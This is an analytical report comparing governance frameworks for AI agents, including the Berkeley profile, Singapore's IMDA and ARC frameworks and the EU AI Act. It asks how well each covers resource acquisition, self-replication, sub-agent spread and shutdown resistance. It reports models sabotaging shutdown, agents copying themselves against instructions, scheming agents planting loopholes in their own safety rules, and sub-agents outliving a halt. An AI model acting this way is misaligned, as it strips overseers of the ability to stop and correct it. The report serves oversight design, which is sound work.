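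The change to Map 1.1 probably matters most, because under NIST's framework an organisation tests for the risks it identified during Map. Under NIST's wording, the minimal assessor in the previous section could describe the grants agent as software that sorts applications and stop there. The Berkeley profile lists loss of control as a risk, so she must either consider whether the agent could obtain resources or interfere with a shutdown, or leave a gap that a reviewer can see.

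According to PPC Land, the loss-of-control category includes agents that act too fast for anyone to monitor, agents that undermine shutdown, rollback or containment, and agents that modify themselves. The profile also covers deception, such as a scheming agent that helps draft its own safety rules and quietly promotes ones with loopholes. A department can guard against that by not letting the grants agent write the procedure for halting it.

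PPC Land describes self-proliferation as agents operating independently and obtaining resources, which could help them increase their capabilities or the scale of their operations. This puts resource acquisition and spread under one heading, although an agent can do either without the other. If the grants agent opened an outside account but never copied itself, it would have acquired a resource without spreading. An assessor who considered self-proliferation far-fetched might dismiss the whole entry and miss the account. A department adapting the profile should therefore list resource acquisition separately.

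Under Map 3.5, the 2025 profile added nothing to NIST's suggestions. The 2026 version tells organisations to set checkpoints based on measurable thresholds, such as how long an agent has run unsupervised or how many calls it has made to other software. A request outside the agent's defined scope can also trigger a checkpoint. The grants department might require an officer to check on the agent after two hours or 500 database calls, and whenever it tries to use a system that isn't on its list. A reviewer could then ask why the department chose 500, which would be much more useful than asking whether it has "defined" human oversight.

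### Autonomy levels

The Berkeley profile defines six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person directly controls a system with no autonomy, to L5, where the agent is fully autonomous and its users only observe. PPC Land reports that L4 and L5 systems need stronger oversight, including emergency shutdown, comprehensive logs and permissions based on each agent's role. Canada's guide on agentic AI does not tie any control to the level of autonomy.

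The rating matters because it determines which controls apply, but this also gives a busy department a reason to choose L3. The grants agent would be hard to place because officers approve every award but nobody approves each sub-agent. It would be sensible to rate the agent by its most autonomous action. Even then, as with Canada's levels, the department should look at the agent's budget and database access before deciding on a shutdown mechanism.

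### Testing the agent under pressure

The profile recommends simulating difficult conditions in tests, such as partial system failures, resource shortages, deadlines and sudden changes in the environment. These are the conditions in which one would expect an agent to exceed its limits while trying to do its job. The department could give the grants agent a large batch of test applications, a Friday deadline and a cloud account close to its limit, then see whether it asks for more capacity or obtains it on its own.

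The Berkeley profile also calls for testing groups of agents, since an agent that behaves safely alone may contribute to harm when it works with others. The department should therefore run the test with the sub-agents switched on and compare the group's results with those of single agents working on parts of the same task. The comparison might show that the department doesn't need sub-agents, in which case removing the power to start them would take less effort than any control on them.

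Passing these tests would be only modest evidence of safety. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile describes many measurement techniques as underdeveloped, particularly for deception and unexpected group behaviour. It also notes that models can sometimes recognise a test, and an agent that behaves well because it has done so may behave differently with real applications.

### Stopping the agent

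Under Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4, the Berkeley profile recommends automatic emergency shutdown, with manual shutdown as a last resort. The triggers include crossing a risk threshold and gaining access to systems or data outside the agent's authorised scope. The second trigger could catch resource acquisition even if the assessor never used that term.

An organisation should decide in advance how severe an incident must be for a full shutdown and when a partial one is enough. It can also withdraw particular capabilities or permissions in response to a trigger. For example, if the grants department's agent rented a slightly larger machine than its limit allowed, the department could suspend its spending and let it continue sorting files. If the agent opened an outside account, a full shutdown would be more appropriate. After any shutdown, the department should investigate the cause and decide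 what to fix before restarting the agent.

The Berkeley profile adds that organisations should prevent agents from circumventing a shutdown, a step that NIST's Manage 2.4 does not mention. It cites tests in which models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. The safeguard is worth having even if ambiguous instructions caused those results.

The grants department would need to prevent the agent's credentials from giving it access to the stop mechanism, remove the agent's ability to restart stopped jobs, and test both measures. Neither PPC Land's account nor the Stanford post describes instructions this specific in the profile, so a department could claim to have "implemented safeguards" while doing something much weaker.

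### Applying the coverage test

On these accounts, the profile does better than the Canadian and NIST documents at naming the hazards:

| Hazard | Coverage | Nearest provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | Explicit, but as part of self-proliferation | Shutdown on unauthorised access, minimum necessary permissions |
| Self-replication | Explicit | Loss-of-control risks, sandboxing |
| Self-proliferation through sub-agents | Explicit for the wider hazard, indirect for sub-agents | Testing of groups, secure delegation |
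| Shutdown resistance | Explicit | Automatic and manual shutdown, safeguards against circumvention |

The result on the second half of the test is more mixed. The profile produces no score and nobody enforces it. If an organisation adopts it, findings would still have consequences at several points. A high autonomy level brings extra controls, and an agent that leaves its authorised scope can trigger a shutdown. The profile also keeps NIST's Manage 1.1, which covers whether deployment should proceed. But the organisation chooses the thresholds and assigns the autonomy level, and it can change both later.

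### The criticism on Stanford Law School's site

The Stanford Law School post, published in March 2026, describes the profile as the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents and agrees with treating agents as untrusted. It argues, however, that the profile identifies these risks well but proposes controls suited to simpler systems. The post offers its author's own catalogue of 48 controls as a remedy. It describes seven of them and gives no test results for any, so the proposed replacements need as much scrutiny as the profile.

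The first objection is that oversight checkpoints come too late. An agent can search for information, call a database, delegate part of the work and revise the result in a single run, so it may have made the decisions that matter before it reaches a threshold. This is a fair criticism of numerical thresholds. If the grants agent opens an outside account on its twelfth call, a checkpoint at 500 calls won't prevent it.

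The objection is weaker against the other kind of trigger, because software can hold an out-of-scope request until a person reviews it. PPC Land also reports that the profile calls for checks on an agent's plans before it carries them out and mandatory human review of high-risk or anomalous actions. The Stanford post discusses neither. But these measures appear with the profile's advice on managing risks, so a team that relied on Map 3.5 alone might install a counter and consider its oversight complete.

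The post's solution is also hard to reconcile with its argument that agents don't work in discrete steps where a checkpoint could be inserted. The proposed solution is a gate that holds sensitive actions until a person approves them, which needs discrete steps too. Such steps do exist, since each purchase, database query or new sub-agent normally requires a separate request that software can intercept. A harmful plan made up of requests that each look harmless is harder to catch, and checking the plan as a whole is more promising in that case. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the profile is among the frameworks that emphasise how an agent reaches an outcome, which also counts against the claim that it treats every action in isolation.

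A second objection concerns sub-agents. When an agent has delegated work and passed on access keys, according to the post, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." This is the post's most convincing point. PPC Land mentions partial and complete shutdowns, secure delegation and tests of agents in groups, but no instruction to make sure that a shutdown reaches every sub-agent. A department in a hurry could halt the main agent, see the queue stop moving and conclude that it had succeeded, although one could argue that a shutdown isn't complete while any sub-agent is running.

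Suppose the grants agent has ten sub-agents that share one database credential. Stopping the parent process might leave all ten running. Revoking the credential would cut them all off from the database, but not from any other accounts they could use. The department therefore needs a current list of sub-agents and credentials, and a halt procedure that covers both. The Stanford author proposes isolating an agent after it has been stopped and capping its spending beforehand. The cap would help even if the list were incomplete, because unrecorded sub-agents couldn't spend much.

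The post also objects that the Berkeley team doesn't explain how the stop mechanism would survive an agent that treats a shutdown as an obstacle to its goal. PPC Land reports safeguards against circumvention, along with sandboxing and other external limits, but the complaint about the lack of detail is reasonable. The post's proposed alternative has the same gap. It describes a kill switch that stops the agent at once, saves its state and keeps a log that nobody can alter, but none of these features prevents an agent with the right credentials from disabling the switch.

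The last objection is that permissions set in advance don't fit an agent whose scope changes as it works. The Berkeley profile acknowledges under Map 3.3 that an agent's scope can expand and contract, yet it recommends fixed roles and the minimum necessary permissions. The two sides are closer than the post suggests, because the profile allows an organisation to restrict an agent's permissions while it is running, and the Stanford author's filter relies on a list of approved actions that somebody also has to write in advance. The filter does add a useful step by checking each action against that list as the agent works and blocking any that aren't on it.

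A fixed limit on resource acquisition is often an advantage. If the grants agent tries to get a second cloud account, the department wants the limit to hold until a person agrees to raise it. But a fixed limit causes trouble when the agent has legitimate work that the department didn't foresee. Somebody then has to be available to approve the change, or staff will probably give the agent generous permissions at the start to avoid being interrupted.

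If officers had to approve every action, they would again grow tired and click yes without checking. The profile instead recommends three tiers of oversight: automated monitoring for routine actions, human review for anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee for the most critical issues. It also suggests that a "guardian" agent could monitor other agents in lower-stakes settings. The department would then need to assess the guardian too, and should give it only the access it needs to monitor the others.

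### Can a deployer do this without access to the model?

The grants department uses a commercial model through its provider's interface. It can't inspect the weights, retrain the model or see the training data. In the 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues assigned each task to whichever organisation had the information, ability or opportunity to do it. A deployer should establish the context of use, request the information it needs from the developer, and report serious problems back.

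The agent profile divides responsibilities in a similar way. According to PPC Land, developers should build defences for safe planning and tool use, and vendors should disclose risks and assess security. Organisations that buy agents should put safeguards for the agents in the contract and require disclosure of the autonomy level. Users should give clear objectives and review approval requests properly. The department is both a buyer and a user.

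An organization without access to the model's weights can still do much of what matters for the three hazards. It can restrict the agent's permissions, cap its spending, keep logs, run it in a sandbox, revoke its credentials and rehearse a shutdown. It can also test the complete agent through the interface, including how the agent responds to a stop order, although it may not be able to tell why the agent responded that way.

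Other recommendations are clearly for the developer, such as removing dangerous information from training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests. Deployers can check the agent's reasoning only as far as the provider reveals it. If the provider reveals too little, the profile recommends treating the agent as untrusted and relying on strict external limits. This suits deployers, because they control those limits.

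The department will also need information that only the supplier has and may not have published. Barrett and colleagues highlight a suggestion from NIST's Playbook to treat a supplier's obstruction of risk assessment as a sign of increased risk. Canada's questionnaire does nearly the reverse by counting unknown risks as small. A department has more influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, so it should ask for the autonomy level, test results and shutdown arrangements then.

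A lack of resources may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of access. The Berkeley profile acknowledges that managing the risks of agents takes more resources than managing those of general-purpose AI, that evaluators need substantial expertise, and that competition may lead companies to neglect the work. A small grants office is unlikely to have a red team or a senior oversight committee. It could still take an afternoon to halt the agent while all its sub-agents are running and check for processes, credentials and accounts that remain active.

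## Singapore's frameworks for agentic AI

The Berkeley profile gives assessors a list of dangers to look for. Two documents from Singapore instead have assessors start with what the agent can do and identify the dangers from that. For the grants agent, an assessor would begin with its budget, cloud account, credentials and sub-agents.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates and promotes the digital sector, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide for organisations that deploy agents. Singapore's digital minister launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces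 New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework's current version, 1.5, dates from May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

The other document is the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework, a more technical method from GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services. IMDA refers readers to it for a fuller list of controls.

### Judging an agent before deployment

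IMDA's guide has four parts: assess and limit the risks at the outset, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The first part contains most of the material relevant to resource acquisition and spread.

IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", the range of actions it can take, from its autonomy, which is how freely it decides what to do. Tools and permissions determine the action-space, while instructions and human involvement determine the autonomy. Canada's autonomy levels can rank a harmless calendar agent above the grants agent. IMDA's two scales avoid this problem because the calendar agent has a lot of autonomy but a very small action-space.

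The organisation then considers factors that affect impact, such as whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It also considers factors that affect likelihood, such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, the involvement of an outside supplier and the number of interacting agents. If the department gave its grants software a budget and sub-agents, several of these factors would change. But IMDA assigns no points and sets no cut-offs, so the department decides how much each change matters and whether the risk left after its controls is tolerable.

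Companies describe in the guide how they have done this. Dayos, which sells business automation, scored each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, diagnoses another 30% for an engineer to approve, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%. This sorting depends on categories that don't overlap, but Dayos lists "access requests" as fully automated and "permission modifications" as forbidden, though granting access often means changing a permission. The grants department could make a similar mistake by treating every purchase alike. A single record search is a one-time purchase, whereas a new account with a search company gives the agent something it can keep using.

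These case studies are the companies' own accounts and mostly describe arrangements, with little on how often the arrangements failed.

### Permissions, identity and isolation

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs, and enforcing those limits through the system. If the grants agent should not rent machines, the department should block any request to rent them, because an instruction in the prompt may not be enough. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an instruction did not stop Claude Sonnet 4 from making copies.

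A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, works under a strict version of this rule. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which records the agent may use and the maximum amount it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't permit. The grants department could issue a similar credential for each grant round, with a spending limit and an expiry date. The limit would be effective only if the agent had no other way to make payments.

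Each agent should also have a unique identity, issued and tracked by a central system and tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Its permissions should normally be temporary and non-transferable, and shouldn't exceed those of the person who authorised it. Under these rules, ten sub-agents couldn't share one database credential, so staff could cut off one without disabling the rest. Limiting an agent to the authorising person's permissions can still allow too much access, since a senior official may have access to far more than a grants agent needs. IMDA also acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well when agents start sub-agents.

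Version 1.5 adds a warning about "agent sprawl", which IMDA describes as the uncontrolled proliferation of agents without central management. The concern is that an organisation will create more agents than it can track, not that agents will copy themselves. IMDA says this can leave agents with unclear origins and old agents that work badly with new ones. A central catalogue would still help the department notice forty sub-agents when it had allowed only ten, provided each had to register before it could act.

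For high-risk tasks such as running code, IMDA suggests a self-contained environment with limited access to networks and data. It also says that tests should resemble real use as closely as possible, but that organisations should weigh realism against the danger of giving an agent access too early to tools that affect the outside world. Canada's exemption for experiments leaves this problem open. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 exercise illustrates the danger.

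GovTech was similarly cautious when it introduced coding agents itself. From October 2025 it limited them to its own staff and less critical systems, and didn't let them connect to outside tools. It set up central logging and a list of approved connections before starting to extend access to other agencies.

### Stopping an agent under IMDA's guide

IMDA advises organisations to design procedures for taking agents offline. An organisation may need to halt an agent after a serious alert until a person has reviewed the problem, or terminate it and switch to a fallback service after a catastrophic malfunction. If the approval system fails or the human supervisor can't be reached, the default should be to deny the agent's action. This rule is valuable for the grants agent, because an officer's absence would then delay a purchase instead of letting it through.

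Unlike Canada's guide, IMDA's doesn't say that the stop mechanism must be external to the agent. It also doesn't warn that an agent might interfere with a stop or carry on after one. It does call for testing whether controls work, and its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, recommends attempting forbidden actions to check that the restrictions hold. A thorough tester could also order the agent to stop in the middle of a task.

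IMDA addresses the problem of tired approvers more concretely than Canada does. It suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposed actions and how long they take to decide. If an officer approves every new sub-agent within two seconds, the approval probably isn't a real control. A low rejection rate alone is weaker evidence of this, since the agent may be proposing sensible actions.

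### How the ARC framework gets from capabilities to controls

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* appeared online in July 2025. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, set out the full method that December. It works in six steps:

1. **Describe the system.** Its components are the model, tools, instructions and memory. Its design covers how the agents connect, what each may access, and how staff monitor them. All agents have these elements, so the associated risks form a baseline.
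2. **List its capabilities.** There are thirteen, in three groups: cognitive (such as delegating work), interaction (such as making payments) and operational (such as running code).
3. **Look up the risks.** Each entry in a register links an element or capability to a type of failure and a resulting harm. The failure may lie with the agent or a tool, or an outsider may have manipulated the agent.
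4. **Score each risk.** The organisation rates impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and keeps the risks that reach its threshold.
5. **Apply the controls.** "Cardinal" controls are compulsory within the method, "standard" ones can be adapted, and "best practice" ones are for high-risk systems.
6. **Judge what remains.** If the residual risk is unacceptable, the organisation needs further measures.

GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* contains 46 risks and 88 controls. Khoo and colleagues suggest including only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This is similar to the evidence rule NIST used for its Generative AI Profile, but easier to meet. One good laboratory study could be enough, so the studies of shutdown resistance would qualify.

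To meet the threshold, a risk must reach both a minimum impact score and a minimum likelihood score. For a hypothetical web-research agent, Khoo and colleagues set the minimums at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which cut 38 applicable risks to 10, with 17 controls. For a hypothetical coding agent, they set both at 3, and 25 of 48 risks remained. The published register contains fewer than 48 risks, so the examples probably come from a different edition, and the counts are best read as illustrations.

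With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, only 6 of the 25 possible score combinations lead to any action. A risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 drops out, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 stays in. This handles rare disasters poorly. Self-replication might score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, so it would drop out under either threshold even if GovTech added it to the register. It would stay in under Barrett and colleagues' advice to track severe and irreversible harms regardless of likelihood.

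### The grants agent in the ARC framework

In the paper's appendix, many controls appear beside a neighbouring risk. For example, a limit on what agents may change in system resources is listed against exposure of sensitive data. A department would have to match them by content, roughly as follows:

| What the agent can do | ARC category | Risks that follow | Most useful controls |
|---|---|---|---|
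| Spend its budget | Business transactions | Unauthorised transactions; leaked payment credentials | A person confirms each transaction; the agent proposes payments and separate software makes them |
| Start cloud machines | System management | Misconfigured resources; overloaded systems | Minimum and maximum limits on what it can change; alerts on abnormal activity |
| Run jobs on those machines | Code execution | Faulty, vulnerable or malicious code | Isolated machines with network access blocked by default; a list of forbidden commands |
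| Use stored credentials | Baseline risks from tools and access controls | Excessive permissions; unauthorised privilege escalation | Narrow access tokens; a unique identity with no shared credentials |
| Start sub-agents | Agent delegation, plus baseline risks from the architecture | Wrong or manipulative delegation; runaway behaviour | Predefined limits on actions; alerts when behaviour drifts; automatic circuit breakers |

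The agent also reads files, searches public registers and plans its own work, and each of these adds further risks.

In the ARC framework, the powers to make payments, manage machines and delegate work add six risks, each with controls attached, before the department considers anything else. This is a much better result than with the Canadian questionnaire, where these powers barely change the score.

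Whether those controls become compulsory depends on the scoring. The department might score unauthorised spending 3 for impact, because the budget is small but public, and 3 for likelihood. With the coding agent's threshold, the risk would stay in the assessment and someone would have to confirm purchases, but with the research agent's threshold, the risk would be dropped and its controls would not be required. A team that found the confirmations annoying could avoid them just by changing the threshold, so a central governance team should set it before anyone scores the agent.

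The last row is the weakest. Khoo and colleagues define delegation as assigning work to other agents and coordinating them. They don't list creating agents as a capability, and no control limits the number of agents. A department could include a maximum of, say, ten sub-agents in its "predefined limits", but it would have to think of this itself.

One compulsory control requires people to be able to interrupt an agent immediately. It applies only to "computer use", in which an agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. The grants agent works through direct connections to other software, so the control would not apply to it, although the department's officers need to be able to interrupt it just as much.

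### Applying the coverage test to both frameworks

| Hazard | IMDA's guide | ARC framework |
|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | Indirect, and fairly strong: unauthorised actions, minimum permissions | Explicit for access and spending; indirect for computing power and outside accounts |
| Self-replication | Absent | Absent |
| Self-proliferation through sub-agents | Indirect: agent sprawl, central catalogue | Indirect, and weak: delegation, runaway behaviour |
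| Shutdown resistance | Indirect: taking agents offline, testing controls | Indirect, and weak: runaway behaviour |

Neither document uses the terms "resource acquisition" or "self-proliferation". The ARC framework still gets an explicit rating for part of resource acquisition because its entry on privilege escalation describes agents gaining permissions beyond those they started with, including through "unintended system behaviour". That covers an agent that exceeds its authority with no attacker involved. The entry on transactions likewise covers spending outside approved limits. Neither entry covers an agent opening an account with an outside company, unless the agent had to pay for it.

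The ARC entry closest to shutdown resistance describes feedback loops in which agents use excessive resources or persist in harmful behaviour "without effective human intervention". An assessor might ask what would make the intervention ineffective, but the entry is about agents reinforcing one another's errors. It is also easy to overlook. Khoo and colleagues leave it out of their worked assessment of the research agent and score the risk of missing audit records twice, probably because of a numbering error.

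On the second half of the test, the ARC framework ties answers to consequences more firmly than any of the other voluntary documents. Each capability an organisation declares adds risks to its assessment, and any risk above the threshold requires controls. IMDA's framework leaves more to the organisation's judgment, though under it an organisation should not deploy an agent if it finds the remaining risk intolerable.

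### What its developers claim, and one small trial

Khoo and colleagues claim that their method applies more scrutiny to riskier systems, lets developers plan safeguards early, and can be extended to cover new risks as evidence appears. They concede that they have not evaluated it empirically and that significant risk is likely to remain after an organisation applies several controls.

The only account of the method in use comes from GovTech itself. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web tool that takes a description of an agent or its code and uses language models to suggest the capabilities and draft the scores, which the user checks and corrects. In a small internal pilot on real systems, staff rated the tool 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All of them thought it had at least halved the time an assessment takes. One participant said it had missed a capability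 of his system.

These figures show that people liked the tool and found it quick. Foo and colleagues also suggest that it covers risks better than manual methods do, but they report no score for coverage, even though they asked participants about it. No independent assessor checked the results, and nobody measured whether the assessed agents caused fewer problems afterwards. The tool's speed also has a drawback, since users who receive finished scores and explanations may approve them without much thought.

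One advantage of the tool over a paper form is that it reads risks and controls from central files, so if GovTech added an entry on self-replication or shutdown resistance, every later assessment would include it.

### What an inventory of capabilities can miss

An assessor who starts from an agent's capabilities can identify hazards without speculating about its motives. Few grants officers could judge whether their agent "seeks resources", and researchers still disagree about why models ignore shutdown requests. But anyone with access to the account settings can find out whether the agent can spend money, and that is enough to justify a spending limit. A colleague can also check this, which makes it harder to answer without evidence.

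The method works less well when a hazard comes from several capabilities together. To install itself on another server, the grants agent would need to read its own files, use a credential, start a machine and run code. The ARC framework includes each of these capabilities, but its register has no entry for the combination. Khoo and colleagues recognise that capabilities can interact, but leave those interactions to the final step on residual risk, where an assessor has no list to work from.

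An inventory also lists only the capabilities that somebody knew about. The ARCvisor participant could spot the omission because he understood his system. If the whole team has forgotten that a database credential carries administrator rights, they will leave those rights out and the form will look complete. Agents can gain capabilities after the assessment, for instance when a supplier updates a tool. IMDA recommends reviewing an agent after such a change, which helps if the supplier announces the change.

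Testing can find some of what an inventory misses. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel tested whether an internal agent at a property company, City Developments Limited, respected limits on data access. The test covered seven user accounts and four areas of the business. Knovel logged in to restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those accounts weren't supposed to reach, and compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. The grants department could similarly try each of its agent's credentials on every system the department can find, including the controls for stopping the agent.

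Shutdown resistance needs a different kind of test, because an agent can resist by continuing to work, which takes no unusual capability. A complete and accurate inventory of the grants agent's capabilities would show that it can read applications and update the queue, and it needs nothing more to keep working after an officer tells it to stop.

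## The European Union's separate duties for deployers and model providers

Unlike the Berkeley and Singapore documents, which are voluntary, the European Union's AI Act is law. It requires certain deployers to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights, and companies that provide the most powerful models to assess, among other things, whether humans could lose control of those models. Neither assessment clearly covers the budget, credentials or sub-agents that a department adds to a model.

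### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to assess a "high-risk" AI system before they first use it. Most high-risk systems are used in areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and essential public benefits. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. This exemption may be reasonable for an assessment about rights, but it leaves out some of the places where an agent that ignored a command to stop could do the most damage.

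The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments were published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original start date, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

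Deployers will have to use an official template. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, published a draft on 16 November 2026 and invited comments until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The office wrote the draft with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and followed the structure of Article 27. It also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. If too many volunteer, the office may choose among them to balance areas of use, types and sizes of deployer, and countries. The criteria don't include how autonomous the systems are, so the trial could easily include no agents.

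### Whether the grants agent is covered

Annex III probably does not cover a system for awarding small-business grants. Its closest entry is for systems that public authorities use to decide whether individuals qualify for essential public assistance. A small-business grant is hard to describe as essential assistance, and many of the applicants are companies, not individuals. The entry would fit better if the applicant were a sole trader who lived on the grant.

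The Omnibus also hints at this in its preamble, where the European Parliament and Council use tools that assess applications for public permits or licences as an example of how bias can arise in "other AI systems or models", meaning ones outside the high-risk category. A preamble doesn't classify anything, but the legislators evidently knew that public bodies screen applications with software that the high-risk rules don't cover. Canada's Directive, by contrast, does cover the grants agent.

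Now suppose the department uses the same agent to triage hardship payments to individuals. This use is much more likely to be high-risk, and having an officer make the final decision wouldn't necessarily change that. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a commentary on recruitment software, reports that the Commission, in its draft guidance, looks at a system's actual influence on decisions, even where a human formally makes them. The department could still try to rely on an exemption for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories. That argument would be weak if money ran out before officers reached the end of the queue, because the agent's ordering would then partly determine who got paid.

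The classification doesn't depend on what the agent can spend, access or start in either version. The duty would still apply to the hardship agent if it lost every credential, and still wouldn't apply to the grants agent if its budget tripled.

### What the assessment must contain

Article 27 lists six required elements. For the hardship agent, a department in a hurry could answer all of them truthfully as follows:

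| Required element | A truthful short answer | What the answer could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system | The agent sorts applications for officers | The budget, cloud account and sub-agents |
| (b) How long and how often | Every working day until the scheme closes | Whether anything keeps running afterwards |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and their families | Outside companies whose systems the agent can reach |
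| (d) The specific risks of harm to those people | Delayed payments; bias against some groups | Any spending, account or copy that harms no applicant |
| (e) How human oversight works, following the instructions for use | An officer reviews each file and can halt the agent | Whether the agent stops when halted |
| (f) What happens if a risk materialises | Staff re-examine the claim, and applicants can complain | How staff would find an account the agent had opened |

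Element (d) narrows the assessment most, because it covers only risks of harm to the people named in (c). If the agent opened an outside account and stored applicants' files there, the department could describe the leak under (d). The department would have nothing to report if the agent opened the account only to rent more computing power, because no applicant would be worse off.

Element (b) is somewhat useful because a department that states when the agent will run sets a limit that somebody can compare with the logs. If a sub-agent were still working a week after the scheme closed, the logs would show it running outside the period stated in the document the department signed. But this comparison only helps after the fact, and the department's answer wouldn't reveal that the agent might outlast the scheme.

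Element (e) comes closest to covering resistance to shutdown. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. A description of the oversight measures should therefore mention this stop mechanism. A careful author might also explain how it affects the sub-agents, but nothing in the list requires a test. Under the coverage test, this is weak indirect coverage. The list does not cover resource acquisition or self-replication.

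The assessment has modest consequences. The deployer must send the completed template to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, so at least one outsider receives the answers. The assessment is not scored, and Article 27 specifies no finding that would keep a system out of service. The deployer must update the information if it considers that one of the six elements has changed, but a new database credential would not change any of the short answers in the table.

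The amendments also let a deployer refer to, or copy from, any data protection impact assessment it has already written under EU privacy law. That assessment is about personal data, so copying from it won't add anything about spending limits or sub-agents.

### Recital 110 and models that copy themselves

The Act does mention self-replication, in the part about general-purpose AI models. Some of these models carry "systemic risk". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and any others that the Commission designates.

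Recital 110 lists the dangers legislators had in mind for this group. They include models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'", models that train other models, and unintended problems of control. A recital explains a law but creates no duty by itself. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

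Some lawyers dislike this vocabulary. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) discuss a G7 code that also warns of "self-replicating" models, and argue that the phrase treats a model's weights like a biological virus. They point out that a model can't copy itself mechanically and can only write a script that might copy files if a badly isolated environment runs it.

They are right about the mechanics, and the point applies equally to recital 110. The hazard remains, though, because a copy made by a script is still a copy, and the script usually runs in an environment that somebody set up for an agent. If anything, the objection is a reason to ask whoever controls that environment about self-replication, which in the example is the department.

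### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad duties for model providers into specific commitments. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary. The European Parliament and Council note that such codes have "limited legal effect", because following one creates no presumption that a provider complies with the law. A provider can still use a code to demonstrate how it meets its duties if the authorities have assessed that code as adequate. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate this another way.

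The chapter lists four systemic risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and includes self-replication, evasion of oversight and power-seeking among the possible causes. No other instrument in the preceding sections makes the hazards as central to a required assessment.

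Signatories also consider three kinds of risk source. Capabilities are what a model can do, propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do. The entries closest to the three hazards are these:

| Source of risk | Closest entries | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | To "self-replicate"; to "evade human oversight"; to operate autonomously; to use tools | Self-replication and shutdown resistance |
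| Propensities | "Power-seeking"; harmful resistance to changes in its goals; collusion with other AI systems | Resource acquisition and shutdown resistance |
| Affordances | Access to tools and computing power; the level of human oversight | What would make any of the three possible in practice |

Separating capabilities from propensities is useful. A provider that reported only how well its model copies itself when asked, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, would not be telling the AI Office whether the model does so unprompted.

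"Power-seeking" is a poor substitute for resource acquisition. It suggests a model that gathers influence as a general policy, so a tester looking for it could reasonably ignore an agent that rents one machine too many to meet a deadline. Resistance to changes in goals also differs from resistance to shutdown. An agent might accept a new task but still refuse to stop before finishing the old one. The definition of loss of control does cover shutdown, because it explicitly mentions shutting a model down.

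### What a signatory must do about it

The process has roughly five steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The four named risks are always included, and the provider also looks for others.
2. **Analyse them.** The provider works out scenarios in which harm could occur, tests the model and estimates the risk. Its tests should match the way people are expected to use the model, including comparable tools and surrounding software.
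3. **Decide what is acceptable.** The provider defines levels of risk in advance, mostly in terms of capabilities, and leaves a safety margin.
4. **Mitigate or hold back.** It proceeds with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.
5. **Report and monitor.** It gives the AI Office a report on the model, watches for problems after release, and reports serious incidents. If a model's weights leave the company's control, including by the model's own doing, the first report is due within five days.

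This process does very well on the second half of the coverage test, because a bad finding can stop a release. Its weak point is step 3, where the provider decides for itself what counts as an acceptable risk, much as an organisation using the NIST framework sets its own risk tolerance.

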